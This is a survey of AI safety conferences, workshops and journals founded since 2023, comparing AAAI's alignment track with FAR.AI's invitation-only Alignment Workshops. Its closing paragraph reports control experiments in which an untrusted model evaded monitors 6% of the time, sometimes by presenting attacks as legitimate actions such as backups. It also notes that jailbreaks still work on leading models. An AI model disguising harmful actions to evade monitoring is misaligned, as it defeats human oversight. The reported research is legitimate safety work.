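# Dedicated AI safety conferences and invitation-only alignment workshops since 2023

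## What a research venue does, and where AI safety work appeared before 2023

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Until 2023, researchers in the field had hardly any conferences or journals of their own. They posted their work online or sent it to the large machine learning conferences and the small workshops held alongside them.

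Since then they have gained several venues, meaning conferences, workshops, journals or forums where people present or publish research. SaTML, a peer-reviewed conference under the engineering body IEEE, covers trustworthy machine learning (the security, privacy, fairness, robustness and interpretability of learning systems). IASEAI is an international association with a yearly conference. The non-profit FAR.AI runs invitation-only Alignment Workshops. ILIAD is a theory conference whose proceedings, or collected papers, led to plans for an Alignment Journal. The organisers made different choices about whom to admit and what to publish.

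### Four things a venue can supply

Students of scholarly publishing usually divide its work into functions. *Integration of Information for Research and Education* (Roosendaal, Geurts and Van der Vet, 2002) lists four, with journals in mind: registering a claim, certifying it through peers, making readers aware of it, and archiving it. *Position* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of the big AI conferences, also includes community building among a conference's purposes. A slightly different division is more useful for comparing safety venues: selecting good work, improving it through criticism, providing a citable record, and enabling personal contact.

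Selection saves readers time, but acceptance means less than outsiders tend to assume. Roosendaal and colleagues, following the philosopher Karl Popper, hold that it marks a claim as worth further criticism and does not guarantee that the claim is true. Criticism often comes from the same reviewers, but it can happen separately from selection. A chair can pick speakers from one-page abstracts without improving their work, and a commenter on a public forum can find a flaw in a proof without having any role in selection. The record is a fixed, dated version that other researchers can cite and hiring committees can count. Contact covers everything that happens because people are in the same room, from new collaborations to objections that nobody would bother to write down.

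Researchers disagree about whether organisers can separate these functions. Chen and colleagues propose year-round global peer review, with presentation and networking moved to regional meetings of 50 to 200 people. Roosendaal and colleagues had doubts about separating certification from the journal. They argued that reviewers judge a claim against a frame of reference provided by the journal and its reputation, and that an independent institution certifying papers in the abstract would have no such frame. Founders of a new safety venue face the same difficulty, because they must decide whose judgement will count before the venue has a reputation.

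### How a paper gets in

At a large machine learning conference, authors submit papers by a fixed date through the website OpenReview. The programme committee, the researchers who choose a meeting's papers or speakers, then sends the papers to reviewers, except for those that are desk-rejected, meaning that an editor or chair refuses them without review. The reason can be purely administrative. NeurIPS (2026), the largest of these conferences, warns in its handbook for authors and reviewers that an out-of-date author profile risks desk rejection, because the organisers use profiles to find conflicts of interest. Editors also desk-reject papers they consider out of scope, which is a risk for work on unfamiliar questions.

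Review is usually anonymous. Double-blind review hides the names of authors and reviewers from each other, while single-blind review hides only the reviewers' names. NeurIPS requires double-blind submission for its main papers, but its 2026 template lets workshops use either system. The planners of the Alignment Journal note that confidential review encourages candour and protects junior reviewers from reprisal, but also lets lazy reviewers avoid consequences and prevents readers from examining the dispute. In a small field, authors' anonymity is limited because a reviewer who has read the preprint (a version posted online before review) already knows who wrote the paper.

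After the reviews, the authors reply, an area chair who oversees a batch of papers makes a recommendation, and a decision follows. The conference schedule limits the time for criticism. In 2025 some NeurIPS authors asked why they could not answer new objections that area chairs had raised after the reviews. NeurIPS replied in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that a fair chance to answer would add weeks to the schedule and derail conference planning. A journal editor, with no event to prepare for, could have allowed another round.

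The same chairs accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions to the main track, an acceptance rate of 24.52%. This rate is a poor measure of the venue's quality because it depends on who submits as much as on how strictly the reviewers judge. A small specialist meeting that attracts only serious entries could accept half of them and still publish better work. The chairs rejected more than 16,000 papers in that round, and many rejected papers go on to another conference, where they take up reviewers' time again. Chen and colleagues add that a paper rejected once has often lost its novelty by the next attempt.

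Venues also differ in whether they are archival. An archival venue publishes the permanent, citable version of a paper, and authors may not publish the same work in another journal or conference, though they can normally keep a preprint online. A non-archival venue presents or reviews a paper and leaves authors free to publish it elsewhere. An archival safety conference therefore competes with NeurIPS for papers, while a non-archival one can accept a paper that later appears at NeurIPS.

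### One paper, five destinations

Two researchers might write a forty-page alignment paper whose main result is a proof that, under stated assumptions, a system trained on human corrections will come to obey them only when it predicts that someone is watching. The paper includes a small experiment to illustrate the result, but it doesn't improve any benchmark score.

If a main machine learning conference accepts the paper, its authors get a credential that every computer science department recognises and a chance at a very large audience; NeurIPS had 13,307 attendees in 2024. To fit the conference's format, they have to put most of the proof in an appendix, which reviewers may skip, and the reviewers may never have thought about the problem. The Alignment Journal's planners, who are promoting a rival venue, say that these conferences favour short-term capabilities over conceptual understanding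 and that their reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated. Chen and colleagues estimate that much AI research stays useful for less than seven months, which is too short for a yearly conference cycle. Delay hurts this paper less than most because a proof does not go out of date when a company releases a new model, though the experiment might.

A co-located workshop is a small meeting held in the same city as a larger conference, either during it or just before or after. It would put the paper in front of people who work on nearby problems. Since most such workshops are non-archival, the authors could collect objections in December and submit an improved version to a conference in January. However, workshops are less selective, acceptance counts for little on a CV, and the authors still have to pay for the flight.

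A journal gives the proof its best chance of a proper check. The editor can look for a reviewer who knows the mathematics, wait for that person, and send the paper back as often as needed. But a good mathematician may not see why the theorem matters, and a traditional journal can be very slow. Journals also do not put authors in contact with other researchers, although conferences have begun to make up for that. NeurIPS (2026) will give 88 papers from three journals a place at this year's conference, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, so work already reviewed and published in a journal will also reach a conference audience.

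An online forum gives the quickest feedback: authors who post a paper in the morning may have a counterexample by the evening. Roosendaal and colleagues describe this as acceptance by readers after publication, instead of by editors beforehand, and they expected some authors to stay away for fear of public rejection. An obscure forty-page proof is probably more likely to be ignored than rejected. The Alignment Journal's planners say that a few forum papers get deep scrutiny, but most work gets little expert attention. Even when a good critic does examine a paper, a hiring committee can't easily tell that it held up.

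An invitation-only meeting selects people, so a paper can be presented there only if one of its authors gets in. FAR.AI's page on its workshops, *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*, directs people who want to attend or speak to an expression-of-interest form. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, an account of the London meeting of March 2026, Lim describes being surprised at how selective the process was. An author who gets in might spend an hour with someone from a company laboratory who has seen the predicted behaviour in practice, which could be more useful than three written reviews. However, such a conversation can't be cited unless the organisers publish something, as they did after the first Alignment Workshop, when Ngo, in *Alignment workshop talks*, released recordings that kept the audience's questions and interjections.

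### Where safety work appeared up to 2022

Much AI safety work before 2023 appeared on forums. The Agent Foundations Forum dates from about 2015, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and the AI Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, described the site as a new hub for technical alignment research, with easier entry for newcomers as a core goal. The founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that an online forum promised much faster and more comprehensive peer review. Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, gathered 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv, and found that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. The ratio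 overstates the forum's share of the research, because a post can be a few paragraphs long. In a separate 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, reported in *Unintentional AI safety research*, "about half" of the respondents called the forum their primary platform for sharing research.

The rest went out as preprints, reports and conference papers. Riedel and Deibel (2020) compiled a database of work on the safety of transformative AI and found about 360 traditionally formatted items from 2016 to 2020, or roughly 70 a year, by 17 organisations with a safety focus, among them DeepMind, OpenAI and university centres at Berkeley and Oxford. They also found an unexplained fall in technical papers in 2020 and listed a move to blog posts among the possible causes, but didn't give it much weight. The main machine learning conferences accepted some safety work. Smaller safety workshops also began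 at larger conferences, with SafeAI at AAAI and AISafety at IJCAI, both from 2019, and an ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS in December 2022. These workshops gave safety researchers a day together each year as part of conferences with a broader focus.

### The venues founded since 2023

Papernot issued the first call for papers for SaTML in May 2022 (*2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2022). Penn State's *NSF Student Travel Grant for 2023 IEEE Conference* describes the meeting as the first stand-alone conference on its subject. The table dates each venue from its first meeting.

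| Venue | Founded | Organiser | Admission | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML | February 2023 | IEEE | Open call; programme committee selects papers | Archival proceedings |
| Alignment Workshops | February 2023 | Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and NYU; later FAR.AI | Invitation, with an expression-of-interest form | Recorded talks |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | October 2023 | Senior Chinese and Western scientists | Invitation | Joint statements |
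| ILIAD | August 2024 | A group of alignment theorists | Application | Talks; proceedings from the 2025 meeting, ODYSSEY |
| IASEAI conference | February 2025 | The association | Open call for papers | Talks and papers |
| Alignment Journal | In preparation since ODYSSEY | The team behind ODYSSEY's reviews | Rolling submission and peer review (planned) | Archival articles (planned) |

People disagree about whether specialist reviewers at these venues judge safety work better than the general reviewer pool at a machine learning conference. Supporters argue that specialists know the literature and can tell an important problem from an unimportant one. Critics worry that a small community reviewing its own work may share blind spots and accept work that an outsider would have rejected.

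People also disagree about whether the new venues form a separate system, with its own authors, reviewers and standing, or an extension of the old one. The table alone is not enough to settle this. SaTML publishes its own archival proceedings, which suggests a separate system. But FAR.AI hosted its first Alignment Workshop, in New Orleans in December 2023, immediately before NeurIPS (Tan, 2024, *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*), so researchers could attend both on one trip.

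## The case for keeping safety papers in the main AI conferences

The main alternatives to NeurIPS for a machine learning paper are ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and the yearly conference of AAAI (the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence). In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted about 15,500 main-track papers at the four conferences in 2025. Several writers who care about AI safety want more safety research to appear at these conferences, where authors get recognised credit, a large audience and reviewers who do not already share their concerns.

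### Credit, readers and outside criticism

In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023), an AI professor at the University of Montreal, addressed researchers who post their work on forums. He had asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not submit to machine learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy to learn. He replied that strangers with useful expertise could contribute if the work reached them, and that machine learning researchers were taking safety more seriously as AI systems improved. He proposed that funders make grants conditional on "legible outputs". He added, cynically by his own description, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, since newcomers must come to them and no stronger competitor makes their work obsolete. Some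 commenters rejected this last point because anyone can read a forum post.

The argument about credit concerns both the field's standing and individual careers. *The role of academia in AI Safety* concedes that universities are slow, bureaucratic and prone to poor peer review, but argues that safety should still become a respected academic field, because academic standing is how the world tells knowledge from quackery. One commenter on Krueger's post observed that junior researchers, many of whom have no PhD, struggle to be taken seriously without a formal record.

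In *You should go to ML conferences*, a 2024 forum post, the author guesses that the big conferences offer two to three times as much work on the safety of present-day kinds of AI as the safety forums do, and classes about a third of one year's best-paper awards at ICML as relevant to safety or alignment. Both figures are personal impressions. The author also argues that work kept on the forums misses mainstream researchers, who rediscover its ideas one to five years later and almost never cite the originals, often because they don't know they exist. The author therefore recommends turning some forum posts into conference papers, starting with those that explain the limits of safety methods other people are likely to try.

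The main conferences offer safety researchers outside criticism that is harder to get elsewhere. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community whose members share funders, offices and friends, and in which a few ideas can dominate. Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a leading funder of safety research. Some researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. Another group compares research on "scheming" by AI systems with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, and warns that worried researchers may over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour. A reviewer from natural language processing could spot a reinvented method, and a reviewer who doubts that models scheme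 would probably ask for better controls. Both would have to read the paper properly, though, and Transformer also reports that overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviewing.

The objections to Krueger were mostly that aiming for conferences would get in the way of research. One commenter, who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper on it, thought that it could halve the research some people get done, or worse, change what they choose to study. He believed he had reached more neuroscientists through direct contact than he would have through journals. Another commenter replied that publication is a public good. Most of the benefit goes to other people, so researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. The two agreed that safety researchers need to communicate with outsiders, but disagreed about whether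 the field already does enough and whether peer review is a good way to do more.

Conference publication is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world" for people working on the most advanced models. A preprint solves most of this problem because colleagues can read it immediately, but authors still spend weeks on formatting and rebuttals.

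Krueger was criticising work that had not been formally published at all. A specialist conference with proper peer review would also meet many of his demands, since authors would have to write clearly and would gain a publication for their CVs. But its reviewers would mostly come from the safety community, so the strongest reason to choose NeurIPS instead is that papers there face more sceptical readers.

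The main conferences have become more open to safety research. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including these four, by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers (roughly 35) in 2020 to 6.4% (about 1,300) in 2025. The share depends on the definition of safety, which here covered aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems, but growth this large would probably remain under a different definition. Publishing at the same conferences has not given researchers the same concerns, though. Silva, who argues that the field neglects harm to Black people, found that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

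*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) offers another reason to keep safety papers in the main conferences. It reviews mainly peer-reviewed literature, finds safety research on a wide range of risks across the whole life of an AI system, and proposes treating this research as part of technological safety in general instead of tying it to existential risk. On that view, safety needs no separate venue because much of it is ordinary engineering research. The finding partly reflects the choice of mainly peer-reviewed sources, and the paper recommends that later reviews include work from forums.

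### AAAI's alignment track

AAAI has opened its main track to safety papers and also created separate tracks for them. It introduced the first for its 2023 conference. AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* pointed to algorithms that cannot guarantee safety and lack robustness under uncertainty. AAAI then announced a track on AI alignment for 2025. The organisers said they wanted to present alignment problems as fundamental questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research".

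They repeated the track in 2026 with the same topics and criteria. The topics run from reward modelling, interpretability and robustness to governance, public participation and the control of systems that surpass human abilities. AAAI (2025) asks reviewers to judge four things:

- whether the paper addresses a problem central to building safe and secure AI systems aligned with human values;
- whether it engages with earlier work in the field of alignment;
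- whether it brings a new method, perspective or analysis;
- whether the evaluation is good enough to prove that the approach helps to achieve or understand alignment.

The second criterion addresses the complaint that mainstream authors ignore earlier safety work. Papers can meet the third and fourth without an experiment, since an analysis can be new and can improve understanding. AAAI does not transfer papers between the alignment track and the main track, so authors must choose one when they submit. If the alignment reviewers find a paper off-topic, it can't be considered for the main track that year.

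The track's 2025 chairs were Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Lindsay Sanneman of MIT, Cem Anil and Joe Benton of the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute. Hadfield-Menell and Sanneman stayed on for 2026, and Sarath Sreedharan of Colorado State University joined them. The track is a compromise between the two sides of the argument, because alignment researchers run it within a general conference.

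For AAAI's 2026 conference, authors submitted full papers by 1 August 2025, learned of first-round rejections on 12 September, answered reviewers in the second week of October and received final decisions on 8 November. The conference opened on 20 January, nearly six months after the deadline. Accepted papers go into the archival proceedings, where the alignment track has its own issue. The AAAI (2025) issue has 66 papers in 586 pages, about nine pages each.

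The number of papers in the alignment track rose from 66 in 2025 to 106 in 2026. That growth is weak evidence of rising interest in alignment in particular, because the whole conference was expanding. AAAI (2026) reports in the preface to the 2026 proceedings that the main track received nearly 29,000 submissions. Reviewers considered about 23,000 of them, nearly twice as many as the year before, and the programme committee almost tripled to more than 28,000 people. The preface doesn't give the number of submissions to the alignment track, so the track's acceptance rate is unknown.

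Some of the accepted papers have little to do with alignment as safety researchers use the word. The 2026 issue, in AAAI's printed edition, includes papers on diagnosing melanoma, writing essays in Chinese and judging the realism of three-dimensional shapes. The shape paper proposes an "alignment metric", but its authors may have meant something else by "alignment". A special track attracts outsiders, as its supporters hope, but some of them submit work on other subjects.

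### Position papers and workshops

In 2025, NeurIPS had a track for position papers, which argue for a view about research and need not report a new experiment. One accepted paper was on alignment. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen et al., 2025) analysed more than 400 alignment papers and argued that alignment should run in two directions, with researchers fitting AI systems to human intentions and also helping people to understand, criticise and adapt to those systems. Without a benchmark score to report, an argument of this kind would have had to compete on the main track with papers that had one.

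Workshops remain the easiest way to discuss a subject that the main programme neglects. The organisers of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* announced the workshop believing it was the first at a top machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. They offered $50,000 in prizes for the best papers and another $50,000 for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk. The size of the second prize fund suggests that they did not expect authors to explain this unprompted.

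Researchers who want to hold a workshop send the conference a proposal, which competes with others for a room. Sui, Alquier and colleagues report in *Workshops at ICLR 2025* that 96 reviewers wrote 512 reviews of 122 proposals, at least three for each. The reviewers checked six firm requirements, including managing conflicts of interest, giving contributed work a place in the programme and planning for in-person attendance. The workshop chairs then compared the highest-ranked proposals on eight softer criteria. They tried to avoid having the same speakers and organisers at several workshops, and to include teams from the Asia-Pacific region, where ICLR met that year. The first aim may be awkward for a small field with few well-known speakers, because two good safety proposals could easily name the same people.

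ICLR accepted 40 workshops in 2025, up from 20 (out of 103 proposals) in 2024. The increase came from adding a second day of workshops, so it doesn't measure demand for safety. Two of the 40 titles clearly concern safety or trust: *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* and *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications*. A generous count would also include the workshops on watermarking AI-generated content, on uncertainty and hallucination, and on AI verification, for a total of five. The *Second Workshop on Representational Alignment* does not belong in the count because that field compares how different minds and machines represent information. Safety workshops therefore made up between 5% and 13% of the total, although researchers could also have submitted safety papers to the more general workshops.

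The proportion at AAAI was similar. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference*, by Alon, Annunziata and colleagues, lists 49 workshops, three of which deal directly with safety: one on AI governance, one on datasets and evaluators for AI safety, and one on preparing for a world with superintelligence. The governance workshop had "alignment" in its title, but its invited speakers talked about regulation, trustworthy AI and data protection law, and its panel debated whether voluntary ethics guidelines can replace binding rules. Someone who came to discuss how to keep control of an advanced system might have preferred another workshop.

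Once the conference has accepted a workshop, the workshop's organisers issue their own call and choose the papers. The organisers of one workshop at AAAI's 2026 conference set a deadline of 29 October in their *Call for Papers* and promised decisions by 13 November, fifteen days later. They asked for non-archival papers of up to eight pages, or four for short papers.

Most workshops choose not to publish proceedings so that their authors can still submit to a main conference. If a workshop did publish them, many authors would send their best work elsewhere. However, these workshops leave no permanent collection of papers, and their organisers have to apply again the following year with no guarantee of a room.

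### Benchmark scores and what the conferences accept

Critics such as the Alignment Journal's planners object to "benchmaxxing", or raising scores on standard tests without gaining much understanding. Navaie (2026) develops this objection further in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Mainstream researchers usually show that a system can do something and report its average performance, whereas safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even when an adversary tries to provoke it or when it behaves differently under test. A score of 99.9% would be excellent in most of machine learning, but the remaining 0.1% matters most for a safety claim. Navaie argues that the usual incentives, novelty and rapid publication, lead researchers to undervalue such rare failures.

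AAAI's alignment track shows that a main AI conference will accept conceptual work. Its 2025 papers include *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* by Garber and colleagues, which presents a mathematical model of whether a machine would let people turn it off. They also include Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* and a paper by Hudson on scoring rules for agents whose predictions can influence what happens. In the 2026 papers, Nayebi uses complexity theory to look for intrinsic barriers to alignment, and Marklund and colleagues study the misalignment that results from treating means as ends. The 2026 papers also include policy research by Wei and Heim, who propose a design for systems to report harms from general-purpose AI.

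Judging by titles, only about a tenth of the 2026 papers are mainly theoretical, philosophical or about governance, and most of the others present a training method, an attack, a defence or an evaluation. Eleven of the 106 titles contain "bench", as in "benchmark", up from one of 66 the year before. The researchers built or applied these tests, which is different from competing for high scores on them, and the field needs good tests. Silva's finding that 94% of safety papers across the ten conferences rely on automated metrics is better evidence for the critics, but it is also ambiguous, because an automated metric can measure either a small improvement on a familiar benchmark or how often an attack breaks through a model's safeguards.

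The attack papers also count against part of Navaie's argument. More than a dozen of the 2026 titles concern attacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), backdoors or poisoned training data. In this kind of research, a rare failure is the main result, and a high average score does not offset it. Reviewers at a general AI conference can evidently reward research that looks for worst cases.

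AAAI's track is a favourable test of whether these conferences accept conceptual work, because alignment researchers chair it and its criteria encourage analysis. Reviewers for the main tracks at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR might be less receptive to the same papers. A list of accepted papers also omits theory that reviewers rejected and theory that researchers never wrote because experiments seemed more likely to get them a job. The 2025 and 2026 papers refute the claim that these conferences exclude conceptual work, but they can't show whether the conferences discourage it.

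Navaie's own pilot study of ten alignment papers found a different gap. None of the papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. The sample is tiny, Navaie coded it alone, and the study did not compare conferences with other venues. Still, the result fits the incentives. AAAI's alignment reviewers must ask whether a paper brings a new method, perspective or analysis, and a paper that carefully repeated someone else's safety test and got the same result would have trouble meeting that criterion.

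## The case for meeting by invitation, without papers: FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI chooses which researchers to invite to its Alignment Workshops, whereas AAAI lets anyone submit a paper and has reviewers decide whether it is good enough. At the workshops, researchers hear short talks and meet each other. FAR.AI neither asks them for papers nor publishes proceedings. Participants get a day or two with other researchers, including staff of the leading AI companies, but no publication for their CVs.

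### What the organisers want

FAR.AI explained its purpose most fully in its end-of-year report, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). FAR.AI argued that AI safety was still a small field compared with the problem and needed both more contributors and more productive ones. It ran workshops to teach machine learning researchers about recent safety work, help them find collaborators and keep them engaged in the field. Krueger wanted safety researchers to reach outsiders by submitting papers to mainstream conferences, whereas FAR.AI invites outsiders to safety meetings.

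In its more recent descriptions of the workshops, FAR.AI emphasizes debate. Its page for the *San Diego Alignment Workshop* describes a series in which leading machine learning researchers and practitioners from industry, academia and government discuss alignment to understand the potential risks from advanced AI and strategies for dealing with them. For London and Seoul, FAR.AI referred specifically to risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

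FAR.AI has not published a reason for doing without papers. The closest thing to one is a line on its *Events* page about sharing early-stage results and making promising research accessible. It has no general objection to peer review, as its 2023 report lists 13 FAR.AI papers in venues such as ICML and EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. Speakers can also publish the same work elsewhere.

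Some of the talks would have been hard to turn into papers. In *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, Tan (2024) recounts how David Bau of Northeastern University rewrote his talk shortly before giving it. Two days before the workshop, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had disabled computers around the world, and Bau was stranded in Zurich, in a hotel that could not check in guests or control its lights. He argued from this experience that engineers must understand an AI system well enough to act when it fails. No peer-reviewed venue could have published the argument within two days, though this also meant that no reviewer checked whether the comparison between a hotel and an AI system holds.

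*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the meeting, describes a talk in which Neel Nanda explained why his interpretability team at Google DeepMind had given up on completely reverse-engineering models. The team now works on tasks with a measurable connection to safety, partly because a simple method had outperformed complex ones in work by Anthropic. Such advice can help other teams plan their research, but a conference reviewer might find no new result in it.

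### From San Francisco to Seoul

FAR.AI did not start the series. Ngo attributes the first workshop, held in San Francisco in February 2023, to researchers from three AI companies and two universities, but does not name them. FAR.AI's page for the *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* gives a similar but vaguer account, and its 2023 report does not include the meeting among the workshops FAR.AI organised that year.

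The San Francisco programme introduced 80 machine learning researchers to arguments many of them would rarely have heard at NeurIPS. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, opened with a talk called "Confronting the Possibility of AGI", and Paul Christiano explained how misalignment could lead to an AI takeover. The organisers also gave time to other views. Boaz Barak recommended focusing on the medium term, and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, which would make some takeover scenarios less likely.

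FAR.AI hosted the second workshop, in New Orleans, ten months later. In his talk *AGI Safety*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, named Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as a co-organiser and explained the programme's four themes. Oversight means specifying what counts as good behaviour, and robustness means getting that behaviour in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Gleave warned against pursuing robustness alone, since a robust system with the wrong instructions would reliably do the wrong thing. Interpretability would help researchers find out why systems fail, and governance would get developers to adopt the solutions. Later programmes kept these themes and added others, such as cybersecurity and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities.

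The table combines FAR.AI's *Past Events* list with its accounts of individual meetings, including *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*, *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*.

| Workshop | Date | Attendance | Adjoining conference | Programme committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | 80 | None | None named |
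| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | 149 | NeurIPS | None named |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | 129 | ICML | Brad Knox (UT Austin), Mary Phuong (Google DeepMind), Nitarshan Rajkumar (UK AI Safety Institute), Robert Trager (Oxford), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) |
| Bay Area (Santa Cruz) | 24–25 October 2024 | 160 | None | Anca Dragan (Google DeepMind and UC Berkeley), Robert Trager, Dawn Song (UC Berkeley), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Adam Gleave |
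| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | Over 150 | ICLR | None named |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | Over 300 | NeurIPS | Adam Kalai (OpenAI), Divya Siddarth (Collective Intelligence Project), Roger Grosse (Anthropic and Toronto), Atoosa Kasirzadeh (Carnegie Mellon), Adam Gleave |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | Over 200 | None | Nicolas Moës (The Future Society), Victoria Krakovna (Google DeepMind), Daniel Kang (Illinois), Adam Gleave |
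| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | Nearly 200 | ICML | Kimin Lee (KAIST), Xudong Pan (Fudan) |

Five of the eight workshops were held alongside a major machine learning conference. The other three took place in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many safety researchers work.

FAR.AI has so far held two Alignment Workshops a year. In January 2026, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that it would expand to three a year and reach new regions, including Asia and the Global South. It lists only two for 2026, in London and Seoul, and none of the eight workshops has taken place in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. FAR.AI named a research workshop run jointly with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, rather than another Alignment Workshop, as its next event after Seoul. For 2027, its events page lists policy conferences in Brussels and Washington but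 no Alignment Workshop.

### Getting an invitation

People who want to attend first fill in an expression-of-interest form. In 2023 Ngo addressed the form to machine learning researchers, but FAR.AI now also invites policymakers and other specialists. Lim, who came to AI safety from physics and industry, had to describe previous experience and interest in alignment, the people or kinds of people worth meeting there, and goals for the meeting, such as questions to answer or progress to make on a project.

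FAR.AI then decides whom to invite. It doesn't publish its criteria or an acceptance rate. Lim, who belonged to a Cambridge AI safety fellowship that accepts fewer than 1% of its applicants, estimates that FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of the fellows who applied. The estimate is uncertain because Lim knew of only about four who got in. Established professors may have had much better odds.

Before the London meeting, participants could use an app called Swapcard to see who else was coming and arrange one-to-one conversations. Lim had three or four of these a day, and more over coffee and meals. Lim was studying whether "unlearning" methods remove dangerous knowledge from a model or only stop the model from revealing it. Measuring a model's answers can't distinguish the two, so Lim wanted to look inside the model. Lim asked many participants why researchers usually study a model's activations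 (the internal signals produced by a particular input) instead of its fixed weights. Several replied by asking what the measurement was for, which Lim found more useful than a direct answer.

Two people independently sent Lim to the same researcher, who had thought about the problem longer than Lim had and criticised the project as if he were reviewing a paper. Another participant suggested a possible collaboration. Lim would have needed a finished paper to get such comments from a conference reviewer, and could not have asked the reviewer a follow-up question over lunch.

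Lim thought selective admission helped because participants trusted that everyone there had met a certain standard. But it also excludes people who might benefit even more. A student without a well-known supervisor or a fellowship has few other ways to meet senior researchers, and in San Diego participants also heard from a panel of the leading funders of alignment research. FAR.AI has not published a direct reply to this objection.

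Whether the workshops exclude newcomers depends partly on who counts as a newcomer. FAR.AI designed the early workshops for people who were new to safety, who could include professors with twenty years in machine learning. A small meeting with many such people may have done more to enlarge the field than an open one full of students who already agreed with the speakers. This argument gets weaker as the same people return. Stephen Casper of MIT spoke at all six workshops from Vienna to Seoul, and Yoshua Bengio gave the keynote at three of the eight. Regular speakers can report progress from one meeting to the next, but they take places on the programme that could have gone to someone less familiar.

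FAR.AI has sometimes opened the events around a workshop to more people. In New Orleans, Tan counted over 500 guests at an evening social, more than three times the attendance at the workshop. In Vienna, around 250 researchers came to an open social. The next day, nearly 100 joined an unconference (a meeting whose participants propose and lead most of the sessions), which had 18 lightning talks and five longer sessions. Anyone can also watch the recorded talks. The recordings help with what Lim compared to a rapid survey of the field, but Lim got more out of the conversations.

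### Who chooses the speakers

FAR.AI has named a programme committee of two to five people for five of the eight workshops. People who want to speak use the same form as other participants, and some speakers are invited directly. FAR.AI does not publish how a committee compares proposals or how many it turns down. It has no equivalent of AAAI's four criteria, so a rejected speaker can't know whether the committee found the work weak, off-topic or less interesting than other proposals.

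A committee planned the programme for the two-day San Diego workshop. Gleave opened the first day with a survey of the year, and Bengio gave a keynote on building AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals. Seven main talks and nine lightning talks followed. The second day began with a conversation between the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. It continued with the funders' panel, five main talks and nine more lightning talks. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI closed the meeting with talks and a panel on safety at their companies. The programme also included time for discussion groups and one-to-one conversations.

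Four of the five committee members appeared on the programme. Gleave opened the event, and Kalai, Siddarth and Kasirzadeh gave talks. They may well have been good choices, but a peer-reviewed conference would normally keep organisers out of decisions about their own submissions, and FAR.AI has published no rule on this.

The AI companies' influence is a more serious worry, since much of the research at these meetings concerns the safety of their products. Company employees, two of whom also held university posts, filled five of the 21 places on the five named committees. They did not have a majority on any committee, and none served on Seoul's. In San Diego, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta gave seven of the 30 main and lightning talks. In London, Google DeepMind's staff gave eight of the 34 talks, counting the keynotes, and no other leading AI developer had a speaker.

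Many of the other speakers criticised the companies or their systems. In San Diego, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that his team could still jailbreak every leading model, although some had improved over six months so that an attack took seven hours instead of ten minutes. His colleague Asa Cooper Stickland tested AI control, an approach that tries to keep a system safe even if it is working against its users. Over three rounds, one team improved the monitoring of an untrusted model while another improved the attacks. The monitors got much better, but 6% of attacks still succeeded when false alarms were limited to 1% of cases. Some attacks worked because the model presented them as legitimate actions, such as making a security backup.

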